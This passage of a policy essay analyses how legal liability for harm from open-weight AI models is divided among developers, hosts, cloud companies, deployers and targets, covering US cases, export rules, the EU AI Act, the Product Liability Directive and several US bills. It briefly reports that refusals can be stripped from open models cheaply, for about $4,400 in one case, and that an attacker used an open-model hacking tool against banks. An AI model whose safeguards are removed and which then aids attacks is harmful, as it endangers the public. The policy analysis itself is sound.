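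When the man runs everything at home, only the developer and the host can still prevent the harm. A developer's filter would also make the model worse at drawing the human body, which artists and medical illustrators would notice. The host can be more precise by removing a model of one woman's face, because its only purpose is to depict her and she can say whether she agreed to it.

Civitai's ban goes much further than that, covering any depiction of a real person, even in material suitable for children. As written, it applies to a harmless cartoon of a politician or a model that an actor trained on their own face. A host that removed models only after a complaint would allow those uses. But a victim can't complain about a model she has never heard of, so a complaints rule works badly for private people. Hosts could reasonably remove any model of a real person that its uploader has adapted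 for sexual images, and wait for a complaint before removing other models of real people.

### What American law asks of intermediaries

American law gives a host little reason to look for harmful models. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires websites to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not cover the models that make them. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, though it is unclear how far that protection extends to model weights.

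In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the group, which had used their sites to recruit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had given the group the same service as everyone else and then failed to stop it, which the Court thought too remote from the attack to count as help. The Court left open that a company could be liable if it supplied something so dangerous that giving it to terrorists would amount to taking part. A site that hosts models for writing emails is in Twitter's position, but one that knowingly kept hosting a model for designing pathogens might not be.

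The Court took a similar approach to copyright in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies accused Cox, an internet provider, of ignoring more than 163,000 notices about customers illegally downloading songs, and a jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. An appeals court overturned part of that verdict, and the Supreme Court reversed the rest in March 2026.

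Under *Cox*, a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a plaintiff can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

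All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson rejected the majority's broad reasoning. Sotomayor wrote that the decision "upends the statutory incentive structure that Congress created", The American Bazaar reports. Copyright law protects providers that act against repeat offenders, but a provider that faces no liability doesn't need that protection.

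*Cox* concerns copyright, not negligence, so it does not decide what a careless host owes the victim of a misused model. In *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability*, the law firm Knobbe Martens still expects the ruling to matter for generative AI. If judges extend its reasoning to generative AI, Hugging Face looks like Cox, since most of its models have lawful uses. An app that only undresses people in photographs looks like a service tailored to unlawful use. Civitai's old bounties fall in between, because the site rewarded people for making models of named individuals but did not ask for sexual ones.

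A host therefore faces the most legal risk when it promotes misuse and fairly little when it ignores misuse. Payment companies demanded more of Civitai than the courts probably would have.

### Checks on cloud customers

A cloud company can ask customers who they are, how they will pay and what they want the computers for. In 2024 the United States proposed making its cloud companies verify foreign customers and report large AI training runs, but the proposal never took effect. Newer measures are mostly about China. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

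On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule, effective immediately, that requires overseas data centres serving companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips that they are not allowed to buy. Similar records could help police trace someone who rented a server for a cyberattack.

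Customer checks miss anyone who doesn't need to rent. The memory that a model's weights take up is roughly

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

in bytes. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each, needs 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 takes up 1,560 gigabytes, so it needs at least six of Nvidia's B300 chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. A cloud company might notice a stranger who rents that much equipment to run a hacking campaign. It will never meet a fraudster who writes emails on a laptop, or a man who makes images on a gaming computer.

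Even when criminals do rent, a company that only supplies the machines usually sees how much computing they use and not the text.

Automatic monitoring also flags many innocent customers when criminals are rare. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, 50 of them criminals. If its monitoring flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everybody else, it will flag 45 criminals and about 1,000 honest customers. If the company closes every flagged account, 96% of the customers who lose service will be innocent. Having a person review every flagged account at $50 each would cost about $52,000, a modest price for keeping 1,000 honest customers online.

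### Where export controls can still work

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods or technology abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still reduce the risks after a model's weights are released, but only at the right chokepoints, which are steps that many users depend on and few companies control.

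A Commerce Department export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) notes that it exempted any model whose weights were already published. The department was not enforcing even that limited rule in the summer of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Sherman's *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026) finds that controls on digital goods have worked much worse than controls on physical ones.

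A hosted model is easier to control than released weights. On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. No government could have Kimi K3 switched off for everybody. The order was also badly aimed, since American customers lost the models too. The department lifted it nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar abilities elsewhere.

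Chips are the other obvious chokepoint because, unlike model weights, they can't be downloaded. The November rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Limits on chips make it harder for a foreign developer to train its next model and for anyone to run the largest models, but they don't stop people from using small models that are already public.

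A government could instead require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. In the United States, that might conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build protections for speech into any licensing system.

### Proposals aimed at hosts of Chinese models

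Most of the leading open-weight developers are in China, so American officials have looked for US companies to regulate instead. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign companies. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped both plans, but the release of Kimi K3 revived the argument, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

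No hosting order had followed by late November 2026. The main steps that year went as follows:

- In June an official panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports.
- The voluntary review system that the White House set up in the summer states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) listed the hosting order among the tools still available.
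- By mid-October the government had still not put open-model companies on the list over claims that they copied American models, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, notes.
- In November officials discussed making companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.
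- On 20 November two committees of the House of Representatives recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and a standard for recording where a model came from (Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

A hosting order makes some sense under the cheapest-avoider test. An American court can make an American cloud company pay, which it often can't do with a developer in Beijing. The host could then refuse the riskiest models or pay for tests. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American data centres also do a lot to spread Chinese models.

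A host can't guarantee the security of a model whose training data it has never seen, and many hosts would rather drop such models than guarantee their security. Their customers could then download the weights and run them privately, without monitoring. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* makes the same point about an outright ban. Switching models would also burden lawful users. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

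The order would also sort models by country of origin, although an American model with the same capabilities is just as useful to a criminal. Zhipu AI was already on the Entity List when GLM 5.3 came out, and anyone could still download the weights. Hosts could comply with a duty to monitor for serious misuse, whatever the model's origin.

### Precautions at the target

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Better safeguards on that model might have achieved little, since the attacker could have switched to another. Bot Mutiny reports a price of roughly $4,400 for cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to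 between 3% and 6%.

A bank that fixes the flaw an attacker needs is safe from that attack, whether the attacker uses an open model, a closed model or no model at all. This is the main argument for precautions at the target, whose benefits go well beyond preventing harm from open weights. The AI Frontiers essay relied on such measures in its argument for openness by default.

**Patching** means installing a software maker's fix for a flaw. It can cost so little compared with the harm it prevents that it passes the Hand formula more easily than most precautions. For example, a fix for web software used by the credit agency Equifax came out in March 2017, but Equifax left the flaw unfixed. Attackers used it from May and took the personal details of about 147 million people. Equifax later agreed to pay at least $575 million.

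AI makes delays in installing security fixes more dangerous, because attackers can now use it to turn a published fix into an attack before the fix reaches users, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox. Waiting two months was careless in 2017, and even a two-week wait may now be careless when the flaw is serious and the software is widely used.

**Screening orders for synthetic DNA** protects against a much rarer harm, someone building a virus from a model's instructions. That person will usually have to order DNA from a company that makes it, and the company can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, do this voluntarily and account for about 80% of the world's capacity by their own estimate. At least two nonprofits give screening software away, so the main cost is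 paying experts to review suspicious orders.

Screening is less effective than one would expect from 80% coverage. In a test made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disguised and split up orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies supplied them. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. An update then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Updating a few screening programs protected every company that used them, and was far easier than changing thousands of published models would be. However, screening does not prevent attacks that need no synthetic DNA.

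**Blocking fraudulent payments** can prevent losses even after a scam message has deceived someone. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the UK, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. Both banks therefore have a reason to stop fraud. The sender's bank can spot an unusual payment by a pensioner, and the recipient's bank can spot a new account collecting money from strangers. Neither needs to know whether a model wrote the fraudulent message. The banks' checks now delay some honest customers' urgent payments.

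### When targets are many, slow or unaware

A developer makes one decision, while its model's possible targets have to make millions. When thousands of businesses need the same fix, some will forget to install it, so a software maker that installs it automatically can usually prevent the harm at lower cost. The same is true of a model developer when every user faces the same fault. This favours placing duties on software makers, payment networks and DNA suppliers rather than on everyone they serve.

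Some targets can't respond quickly even to a known danger. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware disrupted hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft published a fix for the flaw it used. A hospital can't always restart its machines during treatment, and an update may stop an old scanner from working. A small firm may have nobody who reads security warnings.

Liability reduces some of these delays. Equifax held other people's data, so without lawsuits those people would have borne much of the harm from its carelessness. A shop that loses only its own records already bears the whole loss. If it still doesn't install fixes, it probably doesn't know that it should, and a warning or an automatic update will do more good than a fine.

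Some victims can take no reasonable precaution. To prevent deepfakes of herself, a woman would have to keep every photograph of herself off the internet, which is far harder than it is for an app maker to refuse to generate them.

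## Laws and proposals that divide liability

Legislators in different places have assigned liability for unprevented harm to different parties. European law gives some relief to people who share models for free. The main American bills would put more of the cost on developers, but they differ on when someone else's changes to a model relieve the developer of liability.

### The EU's AI Act and the one-third guideline

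The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that supply or use AI in Europe, and regulators can fine companies that break them. It is not a liability law, and the fines don't go to victims, though a breach may help a victim show that a company was careless.

The EU AI Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, but it exempts open models from both duties. According to Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption saves developers paperwork, but it also removes documentation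 that a clinic might want when choosing a model.

The relief does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The largest open-weight models probably exceed that threshold. Their developers must test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. The modifier's duties cover only what it changed.

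A computing threshold is a reasonable way to identify who has built a largely new model, but it is poor at identifying who has made a model dangerous. The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 0.05% of the original computing, and removing refusals usually takes less. Criminals wouldn't file documentation under any threshold, so the gap matters more for honest companies. A start-up could change how a model answers dosing questions with a thousandth of the original computing and have no obligations under this part of the Act.

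Other parts of the Act regulate high-risk uses, including some medical ones. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that legislators have postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the category.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable to victims for harm from defects.

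The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research should qualify if its licence is open enough. A company does not qualify if it charges for the software or takes personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data only for narrow purposes such as improving security. Moonshot gives its weights away but sells access to the same models, so it would have trouble showing that the free release was outside its commercial activity.

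A company that builds exempt free software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software, so it has a reason to test what it downloads. But it is also liable for faults that only the original developer could have found at a reasonable cost.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use, becomes its manufacturer. Unless a more specific safety law applies, the change must meet two conditions:

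- It alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

A company that modifies a product and becomes its new manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect in a part it did not affect. This rule works for a car with new brakes, but it is hard to apply to a fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, and nobody can easily tell which part caused an error such as a wrong dose.

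Under the directive, a modification counts as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it. If a court treated Moonshot's permissive licence as consent, the company could remain liable for changes made by people it doesn't know. A court might instead decide that a general licence is too vague to count as consent.

According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a manufacturer can be liable for a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. An open-weight developer could reasonably be required to publish a correction, but not to install it on other people's computers.

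The directive applies broadly to software but compensates people only for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. The online shop that lost its customer records when a programming tool erased them would get nothing under the directive, because it used the data for business.

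European countries will differ on whether developers are liable for harm from abilities discovered years after a model's release. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that manufacturers normally have a defence if nobody could have found the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany is keeping it except for genetic engineering. A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for harm from the same model.

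### Which countries have adopted the directive

EU members had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Another twelve had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and the firm could find no progress in the other five.

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December, Januschewsky reported that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament. A directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until a country adopts it, so a patient in Austria may have to rely on older law until then.

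The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 8 December. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so that version probably falls under the old rules. A medical chatbot built on it and launched in January would fall under the new rules.

The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 about reviving it. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act does not compensate anybody, and the new product rules leave out most business losses.

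### California's $10m threshold

California's legislature tried a different way of dividing responsibility in 2024 with the bill SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100m to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent these models and their derivatives from enabling mass casualties or comparable disasters, including cyberattacks that did at least $500m of damage.

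A modifier who spent more than $10m on fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have taken over those duties. Below either threshold, the original developer would have stayed responsible. People can remove a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars or less, so developers would have had to plan for almost everyone who did so.

The cheapest-avoider test partly supports this threshold. A company that can spend $10m on fine-tuning can probably pay damages, while someone who spends $4,000 may be anonymous or poor. The threshold therefore roughly sorted modifiers by whether a court could collect from them. But the original developer would also have kept duties for a derivative that a rich company had spent $9m training on virology.

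Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models based on their cost and size, although a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a risky setting.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) a year after the veto. It would create a national right to sue over harm from AI systems, including financial loss. BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) still listed it as in committee in June 2026.

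Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product. They would also be strictly liable for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. Someone who sues over a design must usually show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design. This could be hard to show with open weights, because no known method reliably stops people from removing safeguards.

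Under the bill, a deployer takes on the developer's liability if it makes a "substantial modification" to the system or intentionally misuses it. A substantial modification is a deliberate change that alters the system's purpose, function, design or use and that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated.

Open-weight developers would seldom benefit from this definition. A licence like Moonshot's authorises every change in advance. A stricter licence could forbid people to remove the safeguards, but any developer can anticipate that some will anyway. Even a change that qualifies protects the developer only from strict liability, and only if the change was the sole cause of the harm.

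Under the bill, a deployer may also have to pay whatever the developer would have owed if the developer is bankrupt or outside the court's jurisdiction. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the deployer from the case unless it modified or misused the system. A bank choosing between Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi would thus have a financial reason to choose Ergo, even if Kimi were equally safe.

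The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025) would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits. A court could order a developer without one to stop deploying its product, but the order would have little effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

### Two model bills from the Future of Life Institute

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, published two model bills that state legislatures could adopt. The first is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. It applies to developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, a figure that states could change. A harm counts as catastrophic if it involves any of the following:

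- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness for at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1bn of property damage within a year

The bill would make a developer that releases weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them, or of any model derived from them. If several such developers contributed to a model, they would be jointly and severally liable. The bill would exempt deployers, hosts, cloud companies and universities, though victims could still sue them under other laws. It would also cancel any contract in which one of these parties promises to cover the developer's liability.

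Five years is a long time for an AI model, because open models have been catching up with closed ones within a year. Well before the period ends, a release will usually add little to what criminals can do.

The bill may treat open developers more leniently than closed ones. Its general rule makes developers liable for all catastrophic harm, with no time limit and no requirement that the harm be foreseeable. The section on open weights includes both a time limit and a foreseeability requirement, but does not state whether it replaces the general rule or adds to it.

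Strict liability is easier to defend for catastrophes than for ordinary harm, because few useful releases should cause one. But the bill still makes developers pay for harm without crediting them for benefits to others, which is why Ramakrishnan prefers negligence. A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe will take too little care under either rule.

The second model bill is the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It classifies the most capable models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and it covers ordinary injuries as well as disasters. A developer stops being the manufacturer only if somebody else's "substantial alteration" caused the harm. The alteration must have changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or the last update, and the developer has to prove this.

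The definition excludes routine fine-tuning and any change the developer knew or should have known the release would make possible. For open weights, this excludes almost every change people now make, including removing refusals. The exception might still protect a developer if someone invented a new way to give a weak model dangerous skills.

Under the bill, a court deciding whether a model is defective would consider, among other factors, whether its operators could understand and stop it. Open models do well on this factor when the operator is honest, since a clinic, for example, can switch off its own server. They do badly on other factors, such as whether refusals survive fine-tuning and whether the developer can monitor or withdraw the model. Depending on how a court weighed these factors, it could find a carefully tested open model defective merely because it was open.

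The bill also gives developers a reason to look for dangers. They must keep test results for six years, and if records are missing, a court may assume that those records would have counted against the developer. Developers would then have less reason to avoid testing for fear of creating evidence that victims could use.

### The clinic and a mass cyberattack under each law

Suppose a patient loses $1m because of the clinic's wrong dosing advice. Separately, suppose an unknown attacker removes the refusals from a large open-weight model and uses it to shut down a region's power grid, which costs businesses $2bn.

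| Law or bill | Clinic patient | Cyberattack victims |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Can claim from a manufacturer, which may include the start-up or the clinic | Can claim for injuries and private property, but not for business losses |
| AI LEAD Act | Can claim from the developer, or from the clinic if the developer is out of reach | Can claim from the developer if they prove a defect or carelessness |
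| ARCH Act | Gets nothing under this bill | Can claim from the developer without proving carelessness |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Can claim from the developer, start-up and clinic if the model was defective | Can claim from the developer, and possibly a host, if the model was defective |

In cases like the patient's, the AI LEAD Act would often hold the wrong party liable. The clinic could have prevented the harm most cheaply, but the judge would dismiss it from the case if it used the model without changing it and the developer can pay. The patient could and should still sue the clinic for negligence under state law.

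If the developer were in Beijing, the clinic would be liable in its place, even for a hidden fault in the original weights that the clinic could not have afforded to find.

The Frontier AI Product Liability Act is better for the patient because it can apply to all three parties. But if the original model was too weak to count as a frontier model, the Act would not apply, and the patient would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

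The ARCH Act fits the cyberattack best if the developer has assets that victims can reach. Victims would not have to show which safety test the developer skipped, but they would still have to prove that the attacker used that developer's model.

If the developer were Moonshot, the victims might win in court and collect nothing. The bill exempts hosts and deployers, which protects companies that could do little about the attack but leaves victims nobody else to collect from under it. The AI LEAD Act's substitute defendant, the deployer, would not help either, because the only deployer is the attacker.

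### Dividing the damages among defendants

When several parties are liable, a court has to decide how much each should pay and who bears the loss if one can't. Suppose the court in the clinic case finds the developer 20% responsible, the start-up 30% and the clinic 50%. The start-up has $100,000 and the clinic has $200,000.

| Party | Share of the $1m | Pays if each owes only its share | Pays under joint and several liability |
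|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $200,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Start-up | $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Clinic | $500,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Patient receives | | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

Joint and several liability compensates the patient fully, but the developer pays more than three times its share. The developer could ask the others to contribute, but they have no money left. Some American states have kept joint and several liability, some have abolished it, and others apply it only to defendants who bear more than a certain share of the blame.

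The choice matters even more for deliberate misuse, because a jury will blame the criminal most. Suppose an attack does $100m of damage that the developer could have prevented for $15m, and a jury puts 90% of the responsibility on the attacker. If the developer owes only its share, it pays $10m and saves money by skipping the precaution. Under joint and several liability it would owe $100m, so it would spend the $15m.

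The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* makes an exception to proportional liability when someone carelessly fails to protect a victim from a specific risk of intentional wrongdoing. That person is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. A court that followed this rule could keep proportional shares for the clinic and still give a developer or host enough reason to guard against foreseeable crime.

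The AI LEAD Act makes developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable" only for the portion of harm that each one's own conduct caused. Joint and several liability normally makes each defendant liable for the entire harm, so courts would have to work out what Congress intended.

The Future of Life Institute's product bill lists four considerations for dividing damages: how far each party caused the harm, how far it contributed to the defect, what it knew about the risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. The third helps clinics that never received useful information about the model. But none of the four covers what it would have cost each party to prevent the harm. A legislature that wanted to encourage the cheapest precautions should add this cost to the list.

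### Why a weak rule for modifiers can reduce safety

A legislature might prefer to regulate companies that adapt models for particular uses and leave the original developers alone. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to show how this can go wrong. Their game has a developer and a specialist, which is a modifier that adapts the model for one field. It goes as follows:

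1. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses how much to invest in the model's safety.
4. The specialist can add safety but can't remove any.
5. They sell the product and split the revenue, which rises with its safety.

Either company can drop out, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are

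developer: d × S – B²

specialist: (1 – d) × S – (S – B)²

where B is the safety of the developer's model, S is the safety of the finished product, and d is the developer's share of the revenue. The squared terms mean that each improvement costs more than the one before.

With an equal split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25 of safety and the product reaches 0.50. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below that level, the developer can do nothing, because the specialist would rather pay for all 0.49 itself than leave the market. The table shows the results of putting these numbers into the equations.

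| Rule | Safety of developer's model | Safety of product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule makes the product slightly less safe and eliminates nearly all of the specialist's profit. The last rule doubles the safety and leaves both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to contribute. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this type where both companies get part of the revenue, some weak rule for the specialist alone reduces safety. A rule set at or above the unregulated level can't reduce safety.

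Applied to the clinic, the result suggests that an easy safety standard for medical start-ups could lead a developer to do less medical testing of its own. But the result depends on assumptions that only loosely fit open weights. In the game, customers pay more for a safer product, so the companies have a reason to care about safety even without a law. The game leaves out harm to third parties. It also assumes that everyone obeys the regulator and that the specialist can't reduce safety, which rules out malicious modifiers.

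The result also depends on the developer sharing in the specialist's revenue. Under the model's assumptions, a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing from them would invest nothing in safety even without regulation, so the rule could not reduce its investment. The result is therefore a better argument against relying only on weak rules for commercial modifiers than it is for any particular rule on misuse.

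### Whether exemptions lead developers to open their models

Relief for open models could also change what developers release. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pair of companies, but here the developer chooses how open to make its model, from 0 (no release) to 1 (fully open). A regulator first decides how open a model must be to earn an exemption and what penalty less open models face. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer picks a level of openness, and the specialist decides how much to improve the model.

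A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to improve, but the specialist must pay more of the costs of running it. The developer gives up sales and gains some reputation. Qiu and colleagues found that regulation could lead to three results:

- If the original model performs poorly, the right penalty can make it more open and leave both companies better off.
- If the model performs well, the developer may open it but lose money, while the specialist gains and produces a better version.
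- If the required openness is too high for the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and pays, or leaves the market.

Their formula can be used to estimate how large the penalty must be. Suppose the developer would keep half the revenue from a closed model, full openness would bring it reputation worth 10% of revenue, hosting costs 1%, and the specialist adds little. The penalty would then have to be about 70% of revenue to make the developer open the model halfway. The paperwork that the AI Act waives is unlikely to cost a successful company nearly that much, so the exemption probably helps developers that would have published their weights anyway.

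Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out safety risks, so it can't show whether more openness would be good for the public. It includes no misuse of AI models and no rival developers competing for customers. A legislator could use it to estimate whether an exemption would change a release decision, but would need separate evidence about harm to decide whether to offer the exemption.

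### Safe harbours and the case against developer liability

Opponents of developer liability worry mainly that it would prevent some releases. In a 2023 brief on open models, Stanford HAI warned that liability for downstream harm could discourage developers from publishing weights, because they can't control what other people do with them. This is a stronger argument against strict liability for all misuse than against a duty to run inexpensive tests before release.

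Another objection is that courts decide what counts as reasonable care only after somebody gets hurt, and different juries may disagree. A developer that wants to be careful may not know what to do. To address this, the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed in 2025 that private organisations, licensed and overseen by the government, certify developers that meet their safety standards. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

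A certification safe harbour would protect developers from liability if they take specified precautions. It would reward a developer for testing and reduce some of the risk that the test results are later used as evidence against it. However, a certified developer would have little legal reason to do more than the standard requires, even if it knew of a cheap way to prevent further harm. Victims of misuse would also lose a defendant who could pay damages.

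A developer will risk lawsuits rather than seek certification if certification costs $20m and saves it only $5m in expected damages. If certifiers compete for developers' business, they may be tempted to lower their standards. A legislature could reduce both problems by making certification strong evidence of reasonable care and letting victims challenge it, for example by showing that the developer hid a known danger.

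### Compensation funds

A compensation fund could pay victims when the wrongdoer is anonymous or poor. The United States has such a fund for people injured by certain vaccines and finances it with a small tax on each dose. Similarly, owners of US nuclear reactors carry insurance and must contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. A fund for AI could collect money from developers, and from hosts when the developer is abroad.

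A fund compensates victims more reliably than it prevents harm. Suppose ten developers share the cost of $50m of harm equally. If one of them spends $2m on a safeguard that prevents $4m of harm, it reduces its own contribution by only $400,000, so it won't buy the safeguard. To encourage safeguards, the fund would have to charge more for riskier releases, which would require reliable safety tests. It would also have to determine which attacks involved an open model, or else compensate victims of cybercrime in general.

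### Rules that apply before a release

Regulation before release does not depend on finding a wrongdoer later. Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works well when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and that regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Large-scale misuse of open weights meets both conditions favoring regulation. Developers usually know more than regulators about their models, but regulators can require them to share what they know.

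The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. Government-licensed organisations would also review the largest developers. The bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that had assessed a hosted model could not simply reuse that assessment when it published the weights.

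The reviewers would consider whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Developers would therefore get credit for benefits to people who never pay them, which they don't get under strict liability. The bill also disregards dangerous information that people could already find elsewhere, unless the other source is another AI model. That exception would make it harder for developers to excuse their releases by pointing to each other's. But the bill's definition of risk from weapons covers only help that "is not publicly available", so a developer could still argue that a rival's open model had made the same help public.

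A small developer could fall outside these rules even if its model was dangerous. To count as large, a company and its affiliates must have had more than $50m in revenue and spent at least $1bn on AI development over the previous three years. The bill lets regulators raise these thresholds, but lowering them would require Congress to change the law.
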